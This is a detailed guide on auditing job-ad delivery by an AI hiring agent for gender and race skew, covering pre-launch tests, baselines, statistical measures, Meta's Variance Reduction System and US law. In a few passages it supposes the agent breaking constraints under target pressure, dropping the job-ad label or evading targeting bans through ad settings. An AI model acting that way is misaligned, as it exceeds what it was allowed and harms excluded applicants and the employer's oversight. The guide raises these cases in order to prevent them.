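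Any of these rules may fail if it appears only in the agent's instructions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models under pressure to meet a performance target. The models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, and most did so at least a quarter of the time. In the advertising system in *HOBA* (2026), a language model proposes new bidding and spending limits every hour, and ordinary code forces each number into a fixed range. The parcel company could use similar code to reject any budget that leaves less than $800 for channel B.

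## Measuring whether delivery is skewed

A rule such as the $800 minimum for channel B is a guess about what will keep the parcel company's applicants mixed, so the company has to measure whether the rule works. Before launch, the company can test how the agent responds to different briefs, which is cheap because no ad has to run. Once the campaign is live, the company can compare the people who see the ad with the people who should have had a chance to see it.

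### Testing the agent before launch

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so one good campaign plan proves little. The company should run its brief many times in an ad account where every campaign stays paused, then change one detail and run it the same number of times. If the plans differ more between the two sets than within each set, the changed detail caused the difference.

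| Detail to vary | One version | Other version | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | "Delivery driver" | "Delivery assistant", with the same duties | Requirements, pay, channels |
| Neighbourhood | Depot in a mostly white suburb | Depot in a mostly Black district | Center and radius of the circle, budget |
| Manager's remark | "The crew are mostly young guys" | "The crew mostly start at seven" | Wording, picture, channels |

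The harmless remark about start times is there because adding any sentence can change a model's output. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control. It tested two models that judge whether an ad suits a search query, pairing one engineering job ad with the queries "Jobs for female" and "Jobs for male". It also tried "Jobs for women" to see how much rewording the first query mattered by itself. Some of the differences between the results for men and women matched common stereotypes about occupations. The models also judged the same query and ad differently in English, Chinese and Finnish, so a company whose managers write some briefs in Spanish should vary the language too.

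Suppose the agent adds a heavy-lifting requirement in 5 of 20 runs with the harmless remark and in 14 of 20 with the remark about young guys. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 1% for a gap at least that large if the remark had no effect. If the count had risen only from 5 to 11, the probability would be about 11%, too high to conclude that the remark had an effect. More runs would settle the question at little cost. Morla and colleagues put the cost of running their whole benchmark at less than $10 per model.

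Morla and colleagues also describe an easy mistake to make when a test covers several groups. Suppose the company tries the brief with depots in six neighbourhoods, scores each plan, and compares the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the gap between two runs of the same brief. By chance alone, the spread among six results is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so the neighbourhoods would seem to matter even if they had no effect. The researchers made this mistake in an earlier draft of their paper. The fair comparison is with the spread among six runs of an unchanged brief.

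A test that finds no bias is reassuring only if it would have detected bias had there been any. Morla and colleagues planted a large bias in their data and confirmed that their method detected it. The parcel company can do the same by secretly telling one copy of the agent to prefer young applicants. The test briefs should also be as detailed as real ones. Morla and colleagues cite research by Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simple test prompts but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail.

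A script can compare the settings, but a person or another model has to judge the texts. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, recommend scoring test material with a model from a different family than the one that wrote it, since a model may favor its own style. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggests checking a job ad before publication for wording that changes a model's choices, and testing the ad on the model with a range of invented candidates. An employer that keeps the results has a record to show an auditor.

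Most of the risk in the driver campaign came after launch, when the agent moved money between channels, so testing should continue beyond that point. The company can feed the agent invented results in which channel A is cheaper and its applicants are 80% men, and watch how much of the budget moves. It can then swap the sexes and keep the prices the same. An agent that moves the same amount both times is following price, and only a rule on the budget will stop the shift. If it moves more money when the cheaper channel's applicants are mostly men, it is also responding to sex. The company can also return Meta's error 2909035 to see whether the agent fixes the targeting or drops the job-ad label. It should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model or the standing instructions.

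### Choosing a baseline

Measuring skew in a live campaign requires a baseline, the mix of people that the ad's viewers ought to resemble. Suppose the driver ad reaches 20,000 people and 65% of them are men. The baseline figures below are invented, but they show how much the choice of baseline affects whether delivery counts as skewed.

| Baseline | Men in the baseline | Verdict on an audience with 65% men |
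|---|---|---|
| Adults inside the targeted circle | 50% | 15 points too many men |
| Views of all ads by those adults in the past month | 45% | 20 points too many men |
| Licensed adults who can lift 40 lb | 52% | 13 points too many men |
| People who already drive for a living | 85% | 20 points too few men |

Meta uses the second kind of baseline when it measures its own job ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition. Meta takes the users who fit the ad's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days, then calculates what share of all the ad views in that group went to men and what share to women. People who use Facebook for hours a day therefore count for more than people who visit once a week. This is sensible for testing whether the software treated the driver ad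 differently from other ads, but the baseline also reflects existing differences in ad exposure.

Advertisers can't see Meta's baseline for their ads. Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average audience of the ads that Meta had corrected, which assumes that the correction works. Their estimate nearly matched the make-up of the accounts they had targeted, which gives it some independent support. An employer can get a rough baseline for the area it targets from census data or from the platform's estimates of audience size, which Meta gives as ranges.

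American courts have faced the same choice when comparing an employer's staff with the people it could have hired. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted a comparison between a company's truck drivers and the general population. Later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, it explained that many people can drive a truck or readily learn to, whereas a school district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the area. Both cases concerned workforces, but the same reasoning applies to ads. The adults near the depot are a reasonable baseline for a van driver ad, but for a software engineer ad the company would need to count people with the required skills.

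People who already do the job are usually a poor baseline, because past hiring partly determined who they are. Women owned 39% of US businesses, so in the small-business campaigns that Corpus and Koenecke studied, an audience of 55% men would have seemed skewed toward women when compared with existing owners. The state agency running the ads instead used the state's population, half men and half women, as its baseline because it did not want its ads to widen the gap in ownership.

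The company should write down its baseline before the campaign starts, because someone who picks it afterwards can nearly always find one that the campaign passes.

### Measuring the size of the gap

The simplest measure is the difference between a group's share of the viewers and its share of the baseline. If men are 65% of the viewers and 50% of the baseline, the difference is 15 percentage points. This measure is easy to explain, but it can make serious harm to a small group look minor. If a group is 5% of the baseline and 2.5% of the viewers, the difference is only 2.5 points, although the group received half its fair share of views.

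The ratio of women's to men's chances of seeing the ad shows that harm better. The parcel company's circle holds 150,000 men and 150,000 women. The ad reached 13,000 of the men, or 8.7%, and 7,000 of the women, or 4.7%, so a woman's chance of seeing it was 0.54 times a man's. People often judge such a ratio by the four-fifths rule, from guidelines US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

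The four-fifths rule does not fit advertising well. It was written for choosing among applicants, and the guidelines expressly exclude recruitment practices from the "selection procedures" they cover. They say, however, that a smaller gap in selection can count as adverse impact if the employer has discouraged one group from applying, so a skewed ad may weaken an employer's defense of its later choices. The ratio also depends on what the company counts. Of the women in the circle, 4.7% saw the ad, compared with 8.7% of the men, a ratio of 0.54. The shares who did not see it were 95.3% and 91.3%, a ratio of 0.96. A claim that an ad "passed the four-fifths rule" is therefore unclear unless it states which groups and which rates were compared.

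Meta uses a third measure, called variance, which has little to do with the statistical term of the same name. It adds up the gaps between baseline and delivery for every group and halves the total:

> variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of baseline − share of views|

If men get 40% of the views and women 60%, and the baseline is 50% each, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. This means a tenth of all views would have to move from women to men for delivery to match the baseline. The formula halves the total because each view moved narrows both gaps.

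Variance becomes more useful when there are several groups. Suppose the baseline is 40% white, 30% Black, 20% Hispanic and 10% other, and the ad's views are split 50%, 22%, 18% and 10%. The gaps are 10, 8, 2 and 0 points, so the variance is again 0.10. That number doesn't show that Black users' share fell the most.

| Viewers and baseline | Difference in shares | Ratio of rates | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
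| 42% women, against 50% | 8 points | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 40% men, against 50% | 10 points | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 35% women, against 50% | 15 points | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 2.5% from a small group, against 5% | 2.5 points | 0.49 | 0.025 |

The two measures can give different results for the same ad. With an even baseline, the ratio falls below four-fifths once one sex makes up about 56% of the viewers, but the variance doesn't reach 0.10 until that share is 60%. An employer with a variance limit of 0.10 would therefore approve the ad in the first row, while one using the four-fifths threshold would not. The ratio is better for flagging a skewed job ad because it detects skew against small groups. Variance is useful as a quick overall figure for comparing many campaigns.

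All of these measures can miss skew in combinations of traits, such as age and sex. Suppose an ad's viewers are half men and half women, and half under 40 and half over 40, which matches the baseline exactly. If all the men are under 40 and all the women are over 40, the ad has reached no men over 40 and no women under 40. Employers should ask for a breakdown by age and sex together where the platform can provide one.

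Applying the same measures to applicants also helps show where a gap starts. If women are 35% of the viewers and 35% of the applicants, the gap starts at delivery. If they are half of the viewers but 20% of the applicants, the gap appears after delivery, and the company should look at the listing, the hours and the pay.

### Deciding whether the gap is real

Some gap will always appear by chance. The usual check for two ads is a z-test, which divides the gap between them by the size of gap that chance typically produces. Imana and colleagues used it in their 2021 audit of job ads:

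> z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of men among the two ads' viewers, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of viewers, and *p* is the share of men among both ads' viewers combined.

Suppose the parcel company advertises for drivers and warehouse packers at the same time, to the same audience. Each ad gets 1,500 views, and men account for 55% of the driver ad's views and 48% of the packer ad's. Men account for 51.5% of all views, so the bottom of the formula is √(0.515 × 0.485 × 2/1,500), or about 0.018. Dividing the gap of 0.07 by 0.018 gives a z of about 3.8. Researchers conventionally treat a z beyond 1.96 as statistically significant, because chance alone produces a value that far from zero only one time in 20. It would produce one as far from zero as 3.8 about once in 8,000 times. The true gap is probably between 3 and 11 percentage points.

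**Repeated views.** The calculation treats 1,500 views as 1,500 independent people. If each person saw the ad three times, the sample is only 500 people, and z falls to about 2.2. At four views each, z falls to 1.9, and the gap is no longer significant. The company should therefore use reach, the number of different people who saw the ad, wherever the platform reports it by sex.

Repeated views can also hide a skew. In their evaluation of Meta's system, Imana and colleagues give the extreme example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women have equal numbers of views, so the variance from an even baseline is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman.

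The formula also assumes that the two audiences are independent. That assumption fails if many of the same people saw both ads, and only the platform can tell how many did.

A test on a few hundred people will catch only a large skew. The next table gives the number of people each of two ads must reach for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, if the audiences are about half men and half women.

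| True gap between the ads | People needed per ad |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |

An agent that spreads its budget over dozens of tiny campaigns may leave none of them large enough to test. The company can pool campaigns that had the same audience, creative and goal, or wait until it has several months of hiring to analyze. It can also run paid test ads, which need not cost much. Imana and colleagues spent $20 on each ad in their evaluation of Meta and got an average of about 1,500 views per ad.

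An employer that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 0.05 level when nothing is wrong has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Yashwant and colleagues, who test hiring software at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, made 90 comparisons in one demonstration and corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the p-values (the probabilities that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed) from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at or below its limit, and keeps that result and all those before it. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three results stand. The fourth would have been significant as the only test, but it is above its limit of 0.04.

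Checking one campaign repeatedly causes the same problem. Someone who checks the figures ten times as they build up, and stops at the first significant gap, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Since an agent could check every hour, the company should set the dates of its checks in advance.

**Significance and size.** A statistically significant gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. In the conversions campaign that Corpus and Koenecke studied, the share of men was 48.6%, with a 99% confidence interval (the range of values that fits the data) of 48.0% to 49.1%. The skew towards women was therefore real but tiny. With 150 viewers per ad, a gap of 60% men to 50% is not significant, though it would matter a great deal if it were real.

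A gap that is not statistically significant can be mistaken for no gap. Corpus and Koenecke counted a campaign as balanced if its interval included 50%. After the agency changed how it divided one campaign's budget, men's share of the spending fell from 56.3% to 53.2%, with an interval from 49.5% to 56.8%, so the campaign counted as balanced. But the new campaign had run for only six weeks, so its interval was wide enough to include the old 56.3% as well. Short campaigns pass this rule more easily. It is safer to decide in advance what gap is acceptable, say 5 points, and approve the campaign only when the whole interval lies within that limit.

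### Getting demographic data, and its errors

Meta's breakdown of viewers by age and sex is based largely on what users report about themselves. It is free and the best data most employers will get. Google sorts users into male, female and unknown using their settings or guesses from their browsing. Buying the data elsewhere is no solution, since Corpus and Koenecke cite research in which data brokers' labels were less accurate than a coin flip.

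**Viewers labelled "unknown".** Meta leaves people of unknown sex out of its variance, and Corpus and Koenecke left them out of their main measure. These people are not a random sample, because people with little online history, who tend to be poorer, are more likely to be unlabelled. Some others are non-binary people whom the two labels don't fit.

An employer can calculate how much viewers of unknown gender could change the result. Suppose Google shows the driver ad to 4,200 men, 3,300 women and 2,500 people whose gender it lists as unknown. Men are 56% of the labelled viewers. They would be 42% of the whole audience if every unknown viewer were a woman, and 67% if every one were a man. The audience would be even only if 68% of the unknown viewers were women. That is possible but unlikely, so the skew towards men is probably real. If 60% of the viewers had been unknown, the employer could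 not have concluded much.

Corpus and Koenecke did this more carefully, by simulating the unknown viewers 1,000 times under each of several assumptions about their sex. Most of the simulations agreed with the results for labelled viewers. The skew towards men was larger when they assumed that 58% of the unknown viewers were men, which is the estimated share among all Google users.

**Voter files.** If a platform reports only the location of the people who saw an ad, an auditor can upload a list of voters in which everyone from the same place belongs to the same group, so that a viewer's location shows their group. The audits of Facebook and LinkedIn did this. The method needs public records that include the trait being studied, and only a few US states publish voters' race. It also covers only registered voters whose details match an account. In their 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues uploaded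 between 790,000 and 955,000 names to LinkedIn at a time, and LinkedIn matched about 12% of them.

Matching can also unbalance the audience. In the later evaluation of Meta, Imana and colleagues uploaded equal numbers of men and women and of Black and white voters. After Meta matched them to accounts, the audience was about 45% men and 55% women, and 43% Black and 57% white. An auditor who assumed an even audience would have attributed the gap to the delivery software, although it existed before the ad ran. Auditors can avoid this error by uploading each group separately and noting the size the platform reports for it.

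**Race estimated from surname and address.** Few platforms record race, so auditors and Meta often estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname, then adjusts for how likely members of each group are to live in the person's area. Suppose 50% of people with a certain surname are Black, 40% are white and 10% belong to other groups, and that a Black American is four times as likely as anyone else to live in this postcode. Multiplying the Black share by four gives weights of 2.0, 0.4 and 0.1, so the probability that the person is Black is 2.0 / 2.5, or 80%. It is common to assign a race once its probability exceeds 50%.

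That threshold mislabels many people. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested it on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

These mistakes usually make an ad look fairer than it is, because each labelled group includes people from the other group. Suppose ad 1 reaches 8% of Black users and 12% of everyone else, and ad 2 reaches 10% of all users. In an audience with equal numbers of Black and white users, 40% of ad 1's viewers are Black, compared with 50% of ad 2's, a gap of 10 points. With the North Carolina labels, only half of the people labelled Black are Black, so ad 1 reaches about 10% of them and about 11.4% of those labelled white. Black users then appear to make up 46.7%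 of its viewers, and the measured gap shrinks to 3.3 points. With 1,000 viewers per ad, the true gap gives a z of about 4.5 and the measured one about 1.5, so the auditor would report no significant skew.

Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, errors in estimating race never create a gap between paired ads that the software treats alike, and always shrink a real gap. The main assumption is that the software responds to people's actual race, or to behavior closely tied to it, and not to the estimate. The risk of missing a real skew is greatest in small campaigns. In their simulations with about 650 views per ad, the errors hid a range of moderate skews that correct labels would have revealed.

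Their remedy is to measure the labelling error on people whose race is known, use it to estimate the likely delivery rates from the platform's totals, and then re-estimate how many viewers belonged to each group. This recovered the hidden skews in simulations, but they did not try it on real ads, and it does not account for uncertainty in the error rates. Auditors in other states would have to measure the error again, because surnames and neighbourhoods differ between states. Raising the threshold for labelling someone's race from 50% to 70% also cuts the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%. But it drops people whose names reveal little about race, so the auditor needs a longer list to start with.

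The parcel company doesn't need any of this for its applicants, because it can ask them. Many US employers invite applicants to state their sex and race on a voluntary form. The answers should go to whoever checks the campaign, and the agent and the hiring manager should not have access to them.

### Results that mislead

A campaign can pass a test that compares the ad's viewers with its targeted audience even if the targeting itself excluded people. If the agent targets the list of past applicants, 90% of them men, and the ad's viewers are also 90% men, the variance against the targeted audience is zero. Meta's own measure has this limitation because its baseline starts from the audience that the advertiser chose. The company should therefore compare viewers with both the targeted audience and the adults who live near the depot. A large difference between those two groups is a sign that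 the targeting is skewed.

Two ads from the same employer can distort each other's results by competing for the same people. If the agent runs one ad with a picture that appeals to men and another with a picture that appeals to women, each may look badly skewed while the two together reach a balanced audience. The combined audience can also be skewed when a cheap general ad uses up the budget and a better-balanced one barely runs. Typical signs of competition are a jump in one ad's share of men when another ad starts or stops, and opposite skews that cancel out in the total. To measure who heard about the job, the company should combine the audiences of all its ads for that job and count each person once.

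Researchers decide whether test ads should compete with each other based on what they want to learn. In a paired audit, the two ads compete on purpose, to show which one the software favors for whom. To keep one pair from affecting the next, Imana and colleagues ran their 2021 pairs at different times and generally used a new audience for each, because the platform might have learned from earlier ads who was likely to respond. When they later compared two identical ads, one with Meta's correction and one without, they gave each ad a separate audience so that the two would not compete. The ads could then face different rival advertisers, so the researchers repeated each comparison with three random audiences. An employer that tests two versions of its own ad should also use separate audiences and repeat the comparison.

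When an agent runs the ad, the most likely source of a misleading result is a change during the test. Suppose the driver ad gets 1,000 views in its first three days with a picture of a van, and 70% of them are from men. The agent then replaces the picture, and men account for 40% of the next 3,000 views. The total for the week is 47.5% men, which looks nearly balanced even though neither version was. A sudden shift in the daily figures at the time of an entry in the agent's log is a sign of this problem. The company should calculate the skew separately for each period between changes, and combine the views only to report who saw the ad overall.

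The figures are unstable during a campaign's learning phase, even without a visible edit, and Corpus and Koenecke advise running a test long enough to get past this phase. The total should still include the first days, because people who missed the ad then may not get another chance to see it. To measure what the software does after the learning phase, the company should stop the agent from changing the budget, audience or creative until the test has reached its planned number of people.

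## Correcting a skewed campaign

Suppose the parcel company has measured its driver ad carefully and found that 65% of the viewers were men, in an area where half the adults are women. Its settings excluded nobody, so it has no exclusion to remove. Either the platform has to correct how it chooses viewers, or the company has to change its ad spending to compensate. Corpus and Koenecke name only one platform with its own correction, Meta, which built it because of a housing lawsuit.

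### The 2022 settlement

The US housing department charged Facebook (now Meta) with housing discrimination in 2019. The company chose to answer the charge in federal court, so the case passed to the Justice Department, which sued on June 21, 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The Justice Department objected to the lookalike tools and to options that let housing advertisers target users by characteristics such as race and sex. It also objected to the delivery software, which it said relied partly on the same characteristics to choose which targeted users saw an ad. It accused Meta of disparate treatment, for deliberately sorting users by protected characteristics, and of disparate impact, for the algorithms' effect on different groups.

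Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and, by the end of 2022, build a system to make the people who saw a housing ad more closely match the audience the advertiser had chosen. If the Justice Department found the system inadequate, the agreement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead. In January 2023 the department approved the system, called the Variance Reduction System (VRS), and the two sides agreed on targets for it.

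The targets limit variance, the smallest share of an ad's views that would have to move between groups to match the baseline. In each four-month reporting period, a set percentage of housing ads had to stay within the limit. Imana and colleagues list the percentages in their 2025 evaluation of the system:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
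|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

If the baseline is half men and half women, an ad can go 60% to men and still meet the 10% limit. The targets also allow nearly a fifth of the ads to exceed the 10% limit for race by any amount.

None of this covered job ads, but Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend VRS to employment and credit ads in the United States over the coming year. The extension was voluntary, so no court supervised it, and Meta has not published targets for job ads.

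### How the system adjusts bids

VRS starts when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, employment or credit. According to Meta (2023), once enough people have seen the ad, the system counts the views by sex and estimated race and compares them with the mix of people eligible to see it. If the two differ, the system changes the ad's bids for particular users in later auctions. It keeps measuring and adjusting throughout the campaign.

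The earlier auction for Mark and Julia illustrates the effect. Both live near the depot, but the software estimates that Mark is three times as likely as Julia to click on the driving job. The multipliers are invented.

| Viewer | Parcel company's bid | Job ad's total value | Meal-kit ad's total value | Ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | $2, unchanged | $2 × 3% + $0.01 = $0.07 | $0.05 | Driving job |
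| Julia | $2, unchanged | $2 × 1% + $0.01 = $0.03 | $0.05 | Meal kit |
| Julia | Multiplied by 2.5 | $5 × 1% + $0.01 = $0.06 | $0.05 | Driving job |
| Mark | Halved | $1 × 3% + $0.01 = $0.04 | $0.05 | Meal kit |

The system can therefore narrow a gap by showing the job to Julia or by not showing it to Mark.

The part of VRS that picks the adjustment isn't given Julia's sex. It receives a string of numbers summarizing her as a user, along with the latest measure of the ad's overall gap. Meta trained it on past data by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and error, to predict which adjustment would narrow the gap. If raising bids for users with summaries like Julia's has reached more women before, the system will raise the bid for her. The summary may then work as a proxy for sex, much as online behavior did in Special Ad Audiences, but here the system uses it to include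 people.

Meta also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can use them to work out one person's estimated race. Imana and colleagues doubt that this protects privacy much, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. The noise makes the system harder to audit from outside, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to it.

Meta says the system's goal is to reduce variance "no matter the cause of that variance". The system doesn't test whether women click less on driving jobs because they are less interested. For labelled ads, Meta has in effect decided that predicted interest doesn't justify a large skew.

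Meta says the system has few chances to find an adjustment that works when an ad gets few impressions, and that each measurement takes time to come back. It also says correcting for sex can conflict with correcting for race. In tests by Imana and colleagues, the correction began to take effect only after a few hours. An agent that replaces its ads every day, or spreads $2,000 over a hundred small ones, might get little benefit from the correction, though nobody has tested this.

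It is unclear whether the system corrects for age. Meta launched it for sex and race only and planned to add age later. Corpus and Koenecke list age among the traits it covers, but *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, describes protections only for race and gender. An employer shouldn't count on the system to bring older drivers into the audience.

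### The outside evaluation

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent tests of VRS on real ads. They bought each ad twice, once with the housing label, which turns VRS on, and once without. Running a real housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six other designs: a hair product ad, a golf ad, two education ads, an insurance ad and a financial ad. They tested each design for skew by sex and by race on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours.

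The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 race tests, variance exceeded 10% without the system and fell below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. There was less to correct for sex, because variance was already below 5% in 15 of those 18 ads without the system. The results for sex are therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle a driver ad that attracts mostly men.

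The correction also raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%, and the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same money. For the parcel company, an ad that would have reached 20,000 people would reach about 18,000.

An agent told to minimize costs may undo the correction. If Meta's corrected ads cost 12% more per person than before, the agent may move money to a cheaper sports site. An agent that had run the same job ad with and without the employment label would also find the unlabelled version cheaper, which is one more reason not to let the agent choose the label.

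In a smaller test, the researchers ran the hair-product ad, which Meta's software tends to show to Black women, with the employment label and with the credit label. They ran each version on three audiences.

| Label on the hair-product ad | Black share of viewers |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The eligible audience was about 42% Black, so the housing label almost closed the gap, while the employment label closed roughly a quarter of it. Variance with the employment label stayed above 10% in all three runs. If the employment label also closed a quarter of the gap between men and women, a driver ad that would have gone 65% to men would still go about 61% to men.

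It is quite uncertain whether this result holds for job ads, because the test used one ad design, which was not a job ad, and looked only at race. Meta may also have changed the system since. The result is consistent with Meta's obligations, though, since it had to meet targets for housing ads and had promised none for job ads. Until someone repeats the test with real job ads, an employer should treat the employment label as a partial correction and measure its own campaigns.

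### Gaps in the terms

The settlement's targets are based on impressions, so a platform could meet all of them by showing housing ads repeatedly to the same few women, without showing them to many more of the people who had been seeing too few. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead, meaning the number of different people who see an ad.

The targets also count all ads equally, whatever their size, so Meta could in principle correct the small campaigns and let the largest ones fall within the permitted failures. The researchers estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. If Meta left the largest 19% of these ads uncorrected, as the 10% target for race permits, 78.9% of impressions would escape correction, compared with 19% if it left out ads at random. The calculation assumes that spending on housing ads is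 as concentrated as spending on political ads, and the researchers did not find that Meta had used the loophole. They suggest separate targets for large and small campaigns.

Meta could also meet the targets by levelling down, which means closing a gap by taking something away from the better-served group. If the driver ad reached 13,000 men and 7,000 women, cutting the men to 7,000 would make the numbers equal without reaching any more women. In four of the six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. In another, one group lost a lot of exposure without a corresponding gain for the other. The researchers propose a rule that a correction must not reduce total impressions.

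The outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, could not have caught most of this. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the department's consent. Every four months, Meta gave it totals for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from those totals and compared the results with the targets. It ran no test ads, saw no cost data and had no independent way to check the totals.

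Ebadolahi also wants platforms to ask users which opportunities they want to see. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people turn off relevance predictions for job, housing and credit ads while keeping them for everything else. Julia could then see driving jobs without first clicking on one.

### After June 2026

When the parties agreed on the targets, the Justice Department said that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and there appears to be no public notice that the parties extended the agreement or ended it early. The department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last updated in December 2024, and its separate page for compliance news, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), dates from January 2025. The legal duty most likely ended on schedule, along with Guidehouse's reviews. A lawyer could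 check the docket in the Southern District of New York, where any court order extending the agreement would appear.

Meta doesn't seem to have announced what it would do afterwards. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log of changes to its advertising interface up to November 5, has no entry on VRS or on special ad categories. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because advertisers never received information about the system's adjustments, so Meta could weaken the system or switch it off without changing anything they can see.

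Meta showed some signs of still being committed before the deadline. In January 2025 it widened its credit category to cover financial products and services, which face the same audience restrictions as housing and employment, according to Meta's *Ads and Commerce*. The end of the agreement makes little legal difference for job ads, because the agreement never required Meta to correct them. But Meta no longer risks being taken back to court over a failure on housing ads, and that risk gave it a reason to keep the shared system working.

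### Splitting the budget by group

An advertiser can also correct skew by splitting its budget among several campaigns, each for a different group. Imana and colleagues compared this with VRS by spending $20 on a single VRS-corrected campaign and another $20 on four campaigns of $5 each, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They made 36 comparisons using the same six designs. In the great majority, the split campaigns reached more people in every group and cost less per person.

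Spending the same amount on ads to men and to women doesn't guarantee that equal numbers of each will see them. Suppose it costs 8 cents to reach a man and 12 cents to reach a woman. If the parcel company spends $1,000 on each group, it reaches 12,500 men and about 8,300 women, so 60% of the viewers are men. To reach 10,000 of each, it has to split the $2,000 in proportion to the prices, spending $800 on men and $1,200 on women. Prices change during a campaign, so someone has to keep adjusting the split.

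Corpus and Koenecke tried splitting campaigns by sex on Google with the state agency whose small-business campaigns had shown the ad too often to men or close to evenly, depending on the campaign's goal. One campaign targeted women and the other targeted men, each with half the budget, for six weeks in early 2025. Advertisers can't target only the viewers whose sex Google lists as "unknown", and leaving them out would have hidden a public service from many people. The researchers therefore included them in the men's campaign for part of the week and in the women's campaign for the rest.

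| Campaign's goal | One campaign for everyone | Men and women separately | Men and women separately, with unknown viewers attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% men | 52.2% men | 54.7% men |
| Conversions | 48.6% men | 52.6% men | 49.4% men |

The figures are men's share of the views by people whose sex Google had inferred. In the campaign for clicks, attaching the unknown viewers made spending more even but barely changed who saw the ad. The drop from 55.0% to 54.7% may be chance, since the 99% confidence interval for the 54.7% runs from 53.3% to 56.1%. Separate campaigns without the unknown viewers did better, but women cost more to reach in them, so an equal budget still bought more views by men.

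The campaign for conversions had little skew to correct, and splitting it by sex alone pushed the audience towards men. An employer should therefore measure a campaign's skew before splitting it. Timing also weakens the comparison, because the original campaigns ran from April to November 2024 and the split ones ran in January and February.

Corpus and Koenecke found that splitting raised the cost of a thousand impressions compared with no correction, most of all when unknown viewers were left out. In 2025, Imana and colleagues found splitting cheaper than VRS, Meta's correction. Both can be true if narrowing the audience raises the cost, but by less than VRS does.

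### Why employers can't simply copy it

To split a budget by sex, an advertiser has to tell the platform which campaign is for men and which is for women. Meta and Google forbid this for job ads in the United States. The ban is meant to stop employers from hiding jobs from women, but it also stops them from paying extra to make sure women see a job.

A hiring agent told to get half its applications from women could get around the ban on gender targeting by setting the campaign's special ad category to NONE, or by uploading separate lists of men and women as custom audiences. Meta's eligibility flag might not show what the lists were for. The employer should block both methods in code, because the agent could use either while following its instructions.

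The legal argument is about whether splitting the budget by sex harms anyone. Title VII forbids an employer to classify applicants by sex in ways that would deprive a person of job opportunities. A defender of the split could say that everyone in the circle is in one of the two campaigns, and that the uncorrected ad already reached people unequally. A critic could say that the company used sex to decide how much to spend on each person, which is disparate treatment whatever the motive. No court appears to have ruled on a job ad with a budget split by sex.

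The closest support comes from *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let a California county consider sex when it promoted a woman to road dispatcher. Women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs, and the county was following a written plan to correct the imbalance gradually. An agent that starts favoring women halfway through a campaign has no such plan. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard to prove discrimination, so a man could bring the same claim as a woman.

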